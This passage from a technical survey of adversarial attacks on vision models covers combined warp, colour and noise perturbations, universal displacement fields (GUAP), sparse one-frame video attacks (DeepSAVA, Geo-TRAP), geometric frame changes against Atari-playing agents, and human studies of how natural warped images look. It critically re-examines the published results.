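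The paper reports that the accuracy losses from the warp and the noise add up, and that on MNIST the combined loss is larger than the sum, possibly because of bilinear interpolation. It plots these results without printing the values, but it gives the accuracies without noise. On MNIST, the worst warp alone left 0.01% accuracy. (The later version's 26.0% comes from a coarser grid and a network that resisted random warps better.) Noise can hardly reduce an accuracy of 0.01%, so the larger-than-additive effect on MNIST can only appear with random warps or more resistant networks.

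The one exception was the CIFAR-10 networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly warped pictures. PGD was less effective against them on randomly warped pictures than on unwarped ones. The researchers had no explanation, but one possibility is that these networks were better at recognizing warped pictures, since one of them classified 91.1% of randomly warped pictures correctly and only 90.3% of unwarped ones.

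Laidlaw and Feizi give exact figures for attacks that combine noise of up to 8/255, a different warp (the stAdv displacement field) and their own colour attack, ReColorAdv. ReColorAdv uses a single function to map every colour in the picture to a new colour, so two pixels that started out identical stay identical. Laidlaw and Feizi call such attacks functional because one function changes all the pixels.

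ReColorAdv resembles a displacement field, but it moves colours through colour space instead of pixels across the picture. The attacker chooses new values for a lattice of 16 by 32 by 32 colours and interpolates between them for all other colours. The change along each colour axis has a hard limit, and a smoothness penalty of the same form as stAdv's makes similar colours change in similar ways. Laidlaw and Feizi apply the chosen perturbations in sequence and optimise all their parameters together for 300 steps. A single backward pass provides every gradient, because the gradients for all three types of perturbation are computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.

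The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under each combination. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that, like the standard form, uses only noise.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on noise | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Colour | 3.0% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Noise | 0.0% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| Warp | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Colour and noise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
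| Colour and warp | 0.8% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Warp and noise | 0.0% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| All three | 0.0% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Noise alone reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, so any added effect of combining it with a warp is visible only on the defended networks. With TRADES, noise leaves 64% of the original accuracy and the warp leaves 32%. If the two acted independently, the network would still classify about 17% of images correctly under both, but it classified only 8.6% correctly. For the network trained on noise, the same calculation gives 5.8%, and the measured accuracy was 2.7%. In both cases, the combination leaves about half the accuracy that independent effects would.

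Combining noise with the warp lowers accuracy more than combining it with the colour change, which leaves 22.0% accuracy with TRADES. Much of this difference arises because the warp is stronger on its own at the budgets Laidlaw and Feizi chose. If colour and noise acted independently, accuracy would be about 38%, so this pair also does considerably more damage than their separate effects suggest. Adding colour to the warp and noise lowers accuracy by only another 2.9 points with TRADES and 0.5 points with the other defended network.

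A larger set of permitted images doesn't guarantee a better attack, because the attacker still has to search it. On a network that Laidlaw and Feizi had trained against colour changes and noise together, the warp alone left 2.7% accuracy, while all three perturbations together left 4.6%. The combined attack could have matched the warp by setting the other two perturbations to zero, so the search must have missed better solutions. Combined attacks also need more steps. With 100 steps instead of 300, the accuracy of TRADES under noise alone was nearly the same (53.8%), but under all three perturbations it was 8.1% instead of 5.7%. An evaluator who gives a combined attack the usual number of steps may therefore overestimate the defence.

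### One displacement field for every picture

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. An attacker computes a universal perturbation only once and can then apply it to new images. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one behind ADV², extended this idea from noise to warps. In its method, GUAP, a network produces one displacement field and one noise pattern for a whole dataset.

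A universal warp is at a disadvantage to universal noise because its effect depends on how brightness changes around each pixel. Noise adds the same pattern to every image, but the same warp can brighten a pixel in one image, darken it in another, and leave it unchanged in a third where the surrounding area is uniform. Unlike stAdv, which computes a separate field for each image, a universal warp can't be fitted to the outlines in a particular image.

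GUAP trains the network in these steps:

1. Draw a random input $z$. In the later version of the method, this input stays fixed throughout training.
2. Pass $z$ through an encoder shared by both parts of the perturbation.
3. Let one decoder turn the result into a raw displacement field $d_0$ and another turn it into a raw noise pattern $\delta_0$.
4. Rescale both so that they use their budgets exactly: $d = \tau\, d_0 / R(d_0)$ and $\delta = \varepsilon\, \delta_0 / \|\delta_0\|_\infty$.
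5. Warp every picture in a batch with $d$, add $\delta$ and clip the values.
6. Run the victim on the results, and update the encoder and decoders to raise its loss.

Step 4 uses the corrected formulas from the journal version, *Generalizing universal adversarial perturbations for deep neural networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023). The 2020 formulas omit the raw outputs $d_0$ and $\delta_0$ from the right-hand side, so as printed they give a single number instead of a field. The journal version also allows raw displacements from −1 to 1, whereas the 2020 version limits them to between 0 and 1, which would let each pixel take its value from only one side along each axis.

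After training, the attacker needs only $d$ and $\delta$ and can discard the network. Because the network's input is fixed, training it only serves to produce these two arrays, and an attacker could optimise them directly instead. An earlier noise attack called UAT optimises its noise directly and reaches about the same success rates as GUAP's noise alone.

The loss in step 6 is the average over the $N$ pictures in a batch of

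$$\log(\ell_i + 1),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy for picture $i$, measured against the victim's own answer on the unaltered picture. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the logarithm the attacker could raise the average a lot by making a few wrong answers extremely confident. The logarithm divides each picture's gradient by $\ell_i + 1$. A picture with a loss of 9 has one tenth of its former weight, while one with a loss of 0.25, which the victim still classifies confidently as before, keeps 80%. The search therefore turns to pictures it hasn't yet changed.

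### What the warp budget permits

GUAP measures the size of a field by

$$R(d) = \max_{j} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} |d_p - d_{p+j}|^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $p+j$ is the neighbour of pixel $p$ in direction $j$ (up, down, left or right). For each direction, this is the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring displacements, and the budget applies to the largest of the four. Zhang and colleagues introduced it because stAdv's penalty has an adjustable weight but no fixed limit, which makes it hard to say how strong a warp is.

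They then claim that every pair of neighbours differs by at most $\tau$. This doesn't follow, because a limit on an average allows large individual values. They explain $\tau = 0.1$ as moving a tenth of a pixel's value to its neighbour, which implies that displacements are in pixels. In a 224 by 224 picture, the limit would then allow a single pixel to move by almost 16 pixels while all others stay still, or the two halves of the picture to slide past each other by 1.5 pixels along a sharp tear.

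Even a strict limit of 0.1 pixels on the difference in displacement between neighbours would allow large displacements. A steady stretch of 0.1 pixels per column adds up to 22 pixels across the picture. A uniform shift of any length has $R = 0$, and stAdv's penalty is also zero for such a shift.

The rescaling in step 4 makes this gap worse. Suppose the decoder outputs a field that shifts every pixel by about 0.5 pixels, with tiny variations that give $R = 0.001$. To reach $\tau = 0.1$, the attack multiplies the whole field by 100, and the picture shifts by about 50 pixels. There is no sign that GUAP's training ended in such a shift, since the visible distortion Zhang and colleagues describe is straight lines becoming curved. But $\tau$ alone doesn't guarantee a small warp, so "0.03 of noise and 0.1 of warp" does not describe two comparably small changes.

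### How much the warp adds

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained GUAP on 10,000 images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. They used three settings: noise alone with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, noise with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ plus a warp with $\tau = 0.1$, and noise with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ plus the same warp. The table also includes the best competing universal noise attack from the 2023 paper, with $\varepsilon = 0.04$.

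| Network | Best rival, noise 0.04 | GUAP, noise 0.04 | GUAP, noise 0.03 and warp | GUAP, noise 0.04 and warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 97.40% | 97.06% | 98.25% | 98.47% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 96.40% | 94.80% | 97.00% | 99.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 92.08% | 95.15% | 96.74% | 99.03% |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 90.91% | 90.60% | 94.42% | 97.82% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 84.63% | 84.25% | 86.86% | 89.59% |
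| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 88.59% | 88.58% | 89.45% | 89.56% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 88.75% | 89.23% | 90.09% | 90.09% |

At equal noise, adding the warp always raises the success rate. On GoogLeNet, the share of images that withstand the attack falls from 9.4% to 2.2%. Some gain is to be expected, because the attacker has a warp budget as well as a noise budget. The gain isn't guaranteed, though, because GUAP's rescaling always uses the whole warp budget, even when the warp doesn't help.

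The middle setting is more informative because the combination still beats GUAP's noise alone on all seven networks, even though its noise limit is a quarter lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a warp of 0.1 changes the picture compared with 0.01 of noise. Zhang and colleagues compared the pictures using SSIM, which scores similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the responses of a neural network's inner layers. At similar success rates on GoogLeNet, the combination usually kept pictures closer to the originals on both measures than noise alone did.

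The GUAP experiments lack a control that uses a random field with the same value of $\tau$. Random rotations and shifts alone reduce the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by a third, so part of GUAP's gain may come from distortion in general rather than from the trained field.

GUAP's lead over earlier attacks also depends on which ones it is compared with. In the 2020 paper, the best rival against VGG19 on ImageNet reached 83.78%, 15 points behind the full combination. The 2023 paper included two stronger noise attacks, which reduced the lead to less than 3 points. Part of GUAP's advantage over the older attacks comes from its noise, which beat them even without the warp. When Zhang and colleagues swapped components between GUAP and GAP, an older generator of universal noise, the choice of goal mattered most. GAP pushes each image towards its least likely label, while GUAP accepts any wrong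 label.

On CIFAR-10, the success rates level off at about 90%. An attack that made the classifier give every picture the same label would score about this much, because a tenth of the pictures already belong to that class. Zhang and colleagues observed that each of their universal noise patterns resembles one class, so the attack probably pushes most pictures towards a single label. If so, it is near its maximum on CIFAR-10, and the small gains for ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 are a poor measure of the warp's strength. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the maximum for such an attack is 99.9%.

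Zhang and colleagues' claim to have produced the first universal warp attack depends on their results without noise. They tested several values of $\tau$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ against VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and plotted the results as a heat map. They report that success rises with $\tau$ but state no success rate for the warp alone.

A test on a defended network gives a better idea of the universal warp's strength. The 2023 paper includes a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on PGD noise. Its accuracy was 86.07% on unaltered pictures, 85.43% under GUAP's noise of 8/255 and 81.06% when the warp was added. Universal noise hardly affects this network, so most of the five-point loss must come from the warp. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, a warp computed separately for each picture cut a noise-trained network's accuracy from 84.8% to 16.0%. The networks and budgets differ, but the gap is so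 large that using one field for all pictures probably removes most of the warp's power.

The warp also contributed little when the attacker wanted a specific output. In a test on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, the victim model assigned a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, and the attacker tried to make it output the labels of one chosen street scene for every photograph. The success rate is the share of pixels that get the label from that scene.

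| Noise budget | Noise alone | Noise and warp of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80.04% | 82.24% |
| 0.04 | 91.90% | 93.54% |
| 0.08 | 96.96% | 97.42% |

The gain shrinks from 2.2 to 0.5 points as the noise budget grows. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise pattern looked much like the chosen scene. Noise can add the same scene to every photograph, whereas a warp can only rearrange what each photograph already contains.

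### Fewer training pictures, and other networks

A universal attack is more practical if it needs few training pictures. With 500 pictures, one for every two ImageNet classes, the combination with weaker noise fooled GoogLeNet on more than 60% of the 50,000 test pictures. That is about twice the rate of the original universal noise attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. With 1,000 pictures, the rate rose to about 80%, which GUAP's noise alone needed 4,000 pictures to reach. The combination with full noise exceeded 95% with 1,000 pictures, one per class.

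Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the combination generalises better to unseen pictures. Part of the explanation may simply be that bending and blurring harm recognition to some extent whatever the picture shows, so the attacker has less to learn from examples.

The results on transfer need a correction. According to the caption of the table in the 2020 paper, each row shows a perturbation made for one network and each column a network that it was tested on. The text, however, credits the perturbation made for GoogLeNet with fooling all the other networks more than 82% of the time, which is true only if the columns show where the perturbation came from. The 2023 version repeats the figures with clear labels and confirms the text, so the caption had rows and columns the wrong way round. Correctly labelled, the success rates for weaker noise with a warp are:

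| Made for | On VGG16 | On VGG19 | On ResNet-152 | On GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.25% | 93.95% | 34.75% | 41.59% |
| VGG19 | 90.09% | 97.00% | 31.97% | 31.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.62% | 92.77% | 96.74% | 57.95% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.76% | 93.04% | 82.19% | 94.42% |

A perturbation made for VGG16 also works on VGG19, a closely related network, but fools the other two networks on fewer than half of the images. An attacker who read the table as its caption describes would wrongly conclude that the perturbation works on almost every network.

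According to the 2020 paper, the warp also makes the attack transfer better. We can check this with the 2023 figures, which include GUAP's noise alone at 0.04, by averaging each perturbation's success over the three networks it was not made for. The only large gain is for perturbations made for GoogLeNet, whose average rises from 75% with noise alone to 90% with weaker noise and a warp. The average rises by 3 points for VGG19 and 1 point for ResNet-152, and falls from 60% to 57% for VGG16. The original universal noise of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, when made for VGG16, averages 64% on the other three networks, which is higher than either version of GUAP made for VGG16.

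## Warping the frames of a video

A video classifier takes a sequence of frames and returns one label for the whole clip, such as "haircut". An attacker could run any of the attacks above on every frame, but altering one frame may be enough to change the label. At 25 or 30 frames per second, a viewer sees that frame for only 40 or 33 milliseconds. A warp is also less suspicious in a video than in a photograph, because viewers are used to small jolts from hand-held cameras.

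*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepSAVA, an attack based on this idea. It applies a spatial transformer and additive noise to one or a few frames and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike GUAP, it computes a new perturbation for each video.

### The mask, the warp and the noise

A mask $M$ has a 1 for each frame that the attacker changes and a 0 for every other frame. Each marked frame gets its own displacement field and its own noise pattern. If $U$ stands for all the fields and $N$ for all the noise, the altered video is

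$$\hat X = S(X; U, M) + M \cdot N .$$

The spatial transformer $S$ warps the marked frames of the original video $X$ and copies the rest. The attacker looks for the $M$, $U$ and $N$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(\hat X, X)\big) - \ell(\hat X, y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on the correct label $y$. It has a minus sign, so minimizing the objective increases the cross-entropy. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes visible change.

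SSIM compares small windows at the same position in two pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2mm' + C_1}{m^2 + m'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2k + C_2}{s^2 + s'^2 + C_2} .$$

The first factor compares brightness and the second compares texture. The original window has mean brightness $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the altered window has $m'$ and $s'^2$. The covariance between the two windows is $k$, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the division stable. If we ignore the constants, raising the mean from 100 to 110 without changing the texture lowers the score only to 0.995. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to 0.67 if the texture's standard deviation is also 10, but only to 0.98 if it is 50. An SSIM loss therefore favours noise in the heavily textured parts of a frame.

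Mu and colleagues chose SSIM because norms on pixel differences change a lot under slight rotations and changes of scale. Their own example supports this only weakly, because adding a rotation or rescaling to a noisy frame leaves SSIM at 0.91 or 0.92 but raises the norm only from 3.7 to about 4. SSIM also penalises movement, because it compares windows at fixed positions. If a pattern of one-pixel stripes shifts by one pixel, SSIM in those windows falls close to −1, its minimum.

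DeepSAVA's objective has no smoothness penalty, so only SSIM limits the displacement field. Neighbouring pixels can move in different directions, and ADef's results without smoothing suggest that such a field acts much like noise that follows local contrast. The warp could move the whole frame together, as a shaking camera does, but the objective doesn't require this.

### Choosing the frame

A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient to follow. Mu and colleagues choose it with Bayesian optimisation, a method for searches in which every trial is expensive. It uses the results so far to predict how well untried options will do and how uncertain each prediction is. DeepSAVA repeats three steps:

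1. Bayesian optimisation proposes the mask with the largest expected improvement on the best loss so far.
2. With the mask fixed, Adam fits the displacement field and the noise.
3. The loss that Adam reaches becomes a new data point for the next proposal.

After a set number of rounds, the attacker runs Adam on the best mask to make the final video. For a mask $M$ with loss $\mathcal{L}(M)$, the expected improvement is

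$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} - \mathcal{L}(M),\, 0)\big].$$

The paper writes the subtraction in the opposite order, which would favour masks with a high loss. But its algorithm keeps the mask with the lowest loss, so the printed order is probably a mistake.

In a test on 100 videos of 40 frames each, Bayesian optimisation took 16.1 seconds per video to find a single frame to warp, compared with 70.4 seconds for trying every frame. The two methods had the same success rate on each of the three classifiers. Simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm, two other general search methods, took about 200 seconds. Trying all 40 frames took about 1.8 seconds per frame, so Bayesian optimisation probably tried about nine frames.

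A search that skips most options is more useful when the attacker changes several frames. Trying all 91,390 ways to choose four frames out of 40 would take about 45 hours per video at the same speed.

### What the warp adds, and what the frame adds

The main experiments used 200 test videos from each of two human action datasets, UCF101 (101 categories) and HMDB51 (51 categories), with every video cut to 40 frames. The attacker had full access to three classifiers. I3D's filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. CNN+LSTM summarises each frame with a convolutional network and passes the summaries in order to an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory. Inception-v3 is an image classifier with no component that models time.

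The table gives the success rates on UCF101 with one altered frame and at most 100 optimisation steps.

| Perturbation | I3D | CNN+LSTM | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the first frame | 10.12% | 52.77% | 42.45% |
| Warp on the first frame | 29.99% | 55.27% | 63.91% |
| Both on the first frame | 47.57% | 56.22% | 68.86% |
| Both on a selected frame | 99.89% | 57.22% | 70.39% |

On I3D, adding the warp to the noise raises the success rate by 37 points, and selecting the frame raises it by another 52 points. On CNN+LSTM, the warp adds 3.5 points and selection adds 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The number of frames matters much more on CNN+LSTM, since noise alone on the first four frames succeeds 91.28% of the time.

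For CNN+LSTM, the search usually picks an early frame, so the first frame is already a good choice. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, which describes an earlier noise attack, suggests that this is because a perturbation in one frame can carry over to later ones through interactions between frames, so an early change can affect more frames.

The ablation has no run with noise alone or the warp alone on a selected frame, so we can't tell from it whether the attack needs the warp to reach 99.89% on I3D. The noise-only row is also a poor control. Apart from what look like misprints, its figures match those that Mu and colleagues report elsewhere for the attack from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, which limits the change with a norm instead of SSIM. Some of the difference between the noise-only and combined results may therefore come from the change in objective.

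*Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) had already tested noise on a well-chosen frame. The attack targeted a version of I3D on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, another human-action dataset. Noise of up to 2 grey levels on the 31st of 32 frames changed the label in 83% of cases, and noise of up to 8 levels did so in 99%.

They traced the weakness to the first layers of the network. The first convolution moves forward two frames at a time, and the pooling layer after it keeps every second result, so the network takes one reading for every four frames. The convolution covers five frames, and in the trained network the weights for the last one average 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. As a result, frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 matter far more than the rest.

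The first frame, which Mu and colleagues attacked without selection, is not among these. Their released code, *DeepSAVA*, builds on a different version of I3D, so the pattern may differ. But given Hwang's result, noise alone would probably have done well on a selected frame, and the low figures for the first frame probably reflect a bad choice of frame.

It also raises the question of how much Bayesian optimisation contributes. If one frame in four was vulnerable in DeepSAVA's I3D too, nine frames drawn at random would include a vulnerable one about 95% of the time. Mu and colleagues did not test random draws. An attacker may not need to search each video, because the weak frames in Hwang's I3D were the same across videos. Hwang and colleagues could find the weakest one by adding random noise to just 100 clips.

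Other noise attacks choose frames in different ways. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an agent to select them while the attack runs. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (Du, Liu and Yan, 2022) uses the victim model's gradients to select frames and the pixels within them.

### Equal budgets

Attacks limited to 100 steps can still change the frame by different amounts, because a warp and noise together can change it more per step than either alone. Mu and colleagues therefore also compared attacks under fixed limits on the change, with up to 500 steps. They set one limit on SSIM and another on the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, which combines the Euclidean norms of the changes in each frame. The table shows the results for I3D.

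| Limit | Noise, first frame | Noise and warp, first frame | Noise and warp, selected frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 0.08 | 40.51% | 48.1% | 88.61% |
| Norm 0.09 | 41.77% | 54.43% | 93.67% |
| Norm 0.10 | 60% | 58.22% | 91.25% |
| SSIM 0.98 | 8.06% | 16.56% | 35.44% |
| SSIM 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.20% |
| SSIM 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.46% |

Frame selection helps under every limit. The benefit of the warp depends on how we measure change. Under the SSIM limits, the combined attack does far better than noise alone, but this noise attack keeps the norm small without considering SSIM. Under the norm limits, the gap is at most 13 points, and at 0.10 noise alone does slightly better. However, noise alone was much slower, taking 24,030 seconds in total at the 0.10 limit, compared with 4,110 for the combined attack on the same frame.

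On CNN+LSTM, noise alone did as well as or better than noise combined with warping under all four limits tested. At a norm of 0.08, noise alone succeeded on 55.71% of the videos, compared with 48.57% for noise and warping on the first frame. The samples seem to be small. The paper mentions 200 videos for the I3D comparison, but most of the I3D percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 79, and all the CNN+LSTM percentages to whole numbers out of 70. If CNN+LSTM was tested on 70 videos, the seven-point gap amounts to five videos.

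The paper gives two incompatible definitions of SSIM for a video. The main text sums the SSIM losses of the frames, while a formula in the appendix averages SSIM over every pixel in the video. With averaging, a limit of 0.96 would barely constrain a single frame, since one frame out of 40 could score as low as −0.6. The reported numbers fit the sum better. In the paper's example, a single frame with an SSIM of 0.92 has a norm of about 4, or 0.1 when averaged over 40 frames, and other experiments in the paper also pair an SSIM of 0.92 with an average norm of 0.1.

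### Compression and visibility

Attackers usually have to compress an altered video before anyone plays it, and compression can destroy a perturbation. Mu and colleagues claim that warps survive compression well, while noise may disappear. They say their experiments show this, but they don't report success rates before and after compression, the compression format, or the quality setting.

The claim is plausible for smooth warps. Video compression stores much of each frame as blocks moved from neighbouring frames, and it discards fine detail. This suits warps that shift whole blocks, but not warps that move neighbouring pixels separately, because their effect on the picture is the kind of fine detail that compression discards.

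DeepSAVA's frames also contain noise. If compression removed only the noise, the warp would have to fool the classifier alone, and a warp optimised on its own for the first frame fooled I3D on only 30% of the videos. A fair test would compress noise-only, warp-only and combined videos at the same settings and count how many of each still fool the classifier.

The evidence that viewers overlook the altered frame is also thin. Mu and colleagues describe the frame as "a little bit shaky" but not obviously so, and argue that people notice less in a frame that flashes by than in a still picture. They offer sample videos but no controlled viewer study. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier research that people detect changes over time more easily than flaws within a picture, and one warped frame between two normal ones is a change over time. They also tested their own one-frame attack on viewers and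 report that the change was inconspicuous, but that attack used noise rather than warps.

### Transfer between video models

To test transfer, Mu and colleagues altered seven frames per video and tested the altered videos on other classifiers. DeepSAVA succeeded about 85% of the time in both directions between the LSTM and a GRU, another recurrent network. The noise attack succeeded 64% of the time in one direction and 79% in the other.

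These models are similar, though. Both recurrent networks take features from the same kind of image network, Inception-v3, so a perturbation that corrupts the features is likely to affect both. The results provide little evidence of how well the attack would work if the attacker didn't know what kind of network the victim uses.

Transfer between the recurrent networks and I3D was much weaker in one direction, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. According to the text, the rows of the results table give the attacker's model and the columns give the target, but the discussion that follows fits only the reverse. If the discussion is right, DeepSAVA videos made for the other models fooled I3D 9% to 14% of the time, while videos made for I3D fooled the others 38% to 64% of the time. If the row and column labels are right, the two ranges are swapped. DeepSAVA beat the noise attack in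 every pairing where the noise attack succeeded less than 100% of the time, but its lead was at most 4 percentage points in the direction with the 9% to 14% success rates.

### Geo-TRAP: moving the noise instead of the picture

Despite its name, Geo-TRAP (Geometric Transformed Perturbations) doesn't warp the video. Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, use geometric transformations to search for additive noise with queries alone. (This is a different group from the one behind *Dense Transformer Networks*.)

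An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by changing the video slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two losses. Most random directions give little information about the gradient because a video has so many pixel values. A clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 pixels square, has 602,112 values.

Geo-TRAP draws random noise for only one frame, which takes 37,632 values in this example. It then makes a copy for each frame and gives each copy a random shift and change of scale, set by three parameters. Together the copies form a search direction that depends on 37,680 numbers. The attacker uses two queries to decide whether to move the gradient estimate towards this direction or away from it, then changes each pixel by a small step according to the sign of the estimate, keeping the total change within 10 grey levels.

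On Jester, a dataset of hand-gesture videos, Geo-TRAP fooled the SlowFast network on every video with an average of 521 queries, compared with 1,906 for the best competing method. It was less effective in a targeted attack on another network, TPN, with UCF101 videos, where it succeeded 40% of the time after an average of 141,629 queries.

The geometric structure seems to help beyond reducing the number of values. Repeating the same noise in every frame needs slightly fewer numbers than Geo-TRAP, but over 1,000 videos it gave first gradient estimates that were further from the true gradient. More flexible transformations, which added rotation or used a full affine transformation with six parameters, tended to require more queries. Li and colleagues suggest that shifts and scaling already disrupt the apparent motion enough, so extra parameters only enlarge the search.

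Geo-TRAP's final perturbation is ordinary noise within a maximum-norm budget, which adversarial training on such noise is meant to defend against. Its success is therefore not evidence that video classifiers are sensitive to content being shifted within a frame.

Published tests of real warps on video models appear to cover only older classifiers. *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) extends DeepSAVA with adversarial training, but its main attack result is still the one-frame attack on I3D. No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to warp the frames given to a current video transformer or multimodal model, so DeepSAVA's success rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for those models.

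### Tilted and shifted frames for game-playing agents

A program that plays a video game also receives a stream of frames, but it chooses an action after each observation instead of giving one label at the end. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) applied simple changes to the frames seen by agents that had learned to play Atari games. Each change stayed the same throughout a game and needed no gradients and no new search for each frame. The paper compared these changes with C&W noise computed from the agent's own network.

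The table gives the agents' average scores. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and Pong's minimum is −21. The values in brackets are the angle, the shift in pixels along each axis, or the furthest a corner moved in a perspective change.

| Game | C&W noise | Rotation | Shift | Perspective change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 15 | 2 (1.4°) | 13 (1, 1) | 1 (1) |
| JamesBond | 285 | 190 (1.6°) | 70 (0, 1) | 75 (1) |
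| Pong | −20.8 | −20.6 (3°) | −21.0 (2, 1) | −20.9 (3) |
| Riverraid | 1,168 | 873 (1.8°) | 988 (1, 2) | 486 (2) |
| TimePilot | 4,090 | 3,150 (5°) | 3,560 (2, 2) | 3,550 (3) |

In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the geometric change lowered the score more than C&W did, although several differences are within the margin of error. The changed frame was also closer to the original by LPIPS in all 15. However, C&W searches for the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action, whether or not that action is damaging. An attack designed to cause the worst action might have lowered the scores further. The settings for the geometric changes also differ from game to game, so Korkmaz probably tuned them for each game, which amounts to a small search.

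Blur may explain part of the effect of rotation. In most of the games, blurring the frames without moving them gave scores similar to those under rotation, such as 190 in JamesBond and 820 in Riverraid. Whole-pixel shifts add no blur, so they are better evidence that movement matters. In JamesBond, shifting the frames by one pixel along one axis reduced the score to 70.

Korkmaz also found that agents adversarially trained against norm-bounded noise were more vulnerable to several of these simple changes than agents with ordinary training.

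## How plausible the warped images look to people

An attack's success rate measures how often the classifier errs, but a warped image is an adversarial example only if a person still sees the original content. Researchers usually test this by asking people whether they notice the change, which doesn't measure whether they still see the same content. Someone may notice a change when the original is shown alongside, yet find the warped image natural on its own. An image can also look natural but show something else, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9.

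How plausible a warped image must look depends on who sees it. If nobody does, as in automatic sorting, the attacker only needs the correct label to stay the same. If a moderator checks the image, it also has to look natural, but the moderator rarely has the original for comparison. Only someone with both versions can notice a small change that leaves the image looking natural.

### Whether the label stays the same

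Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees, which rules out turning a 6 into a 9. Displacement fields are more likely to change the true label, at least on handwritten digits. ADef, for example, bent a 4 until it resembled a 9. Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice stAdv's changes to digits because handwriting contains similar deformations. For the same reason, a warp can turn a digit into a natural-looking example of another class. The classifier's new answer is then correct but still counts as an error in the attack's success rate.

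*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested directly whether people could still recognise digits after an attack raised selected pixels to full brightness. In one experiment, 184 people judged 1,707 altered digits. They recognised the digits much less often once the attack had changed more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 out of 784). The attack could stay below that threshold for about 97% of digits, so most of its successes were real errors on digits people could still recognise.

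None of the four warp studies described below asked people to name what a picture showed. stAdv's attacks on MNIST almost always succeeded, but the evidence that the warped digits still match their original labels is a set of sample pictures.

### stAdv's two-second test

Xiao and colleagues tested realism on photographs. They made 600 altered pictures that Inception-v3 assigned to a chosen wrong label, and searched for the smoothness weight that fooled the model with the least deformation. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers, with at most 50 trials each.

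Participants chose the altered picture in 47.01% ± 1.96% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The paper doesn't define the margin, but it is probably a 95% margin, which would be about 1.9 points for 2,740 independent answers. If so, 50% lies just outside it, and people slightly preferred the originals. This result would occur if they recognised the altered picture in 6% of trials and guessed in the rest.

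The study supports the claim that mildly warped photographs look realistic at a glance. It doesn't show that people miss the change, because someone can see that two pictures differ without knowing which is the original. It also used only one setting, chosen for low deformation, so it doesn't show how quickly realism declines with stronger warping.

The study didn't test noise either, yet Zhang and colleagues' GUAP paper cites it as proof that warps are harder to notice than additive perturbations. Near-chance results are possible with noise too. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared photographs of faces side by side with noisy versions. When the noise was limited to 4/255, they picked out the altered photograph no better than chance.

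### Warps beside noise

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the same test for warps and noise. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The pictures came from 100 ImageNet classes, and each attack targeted a classifier adversarially trained against that same attack.

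The first percentage in each cell is the share of pairs that people called different. The second is the attack's success rate.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, maximum norm (2, 4 and 8 grey levels) | 7%; 30.4% | 11%; 44.3% | 39%; 55.7% |
| Noise, Euclidean norm | 8%; 40.6% | 12%; 59.0% | 51%; 88.5% |
| stAdv warp | 8%; 28.1% | 17%; 34.7% | 37%; 55.4% |
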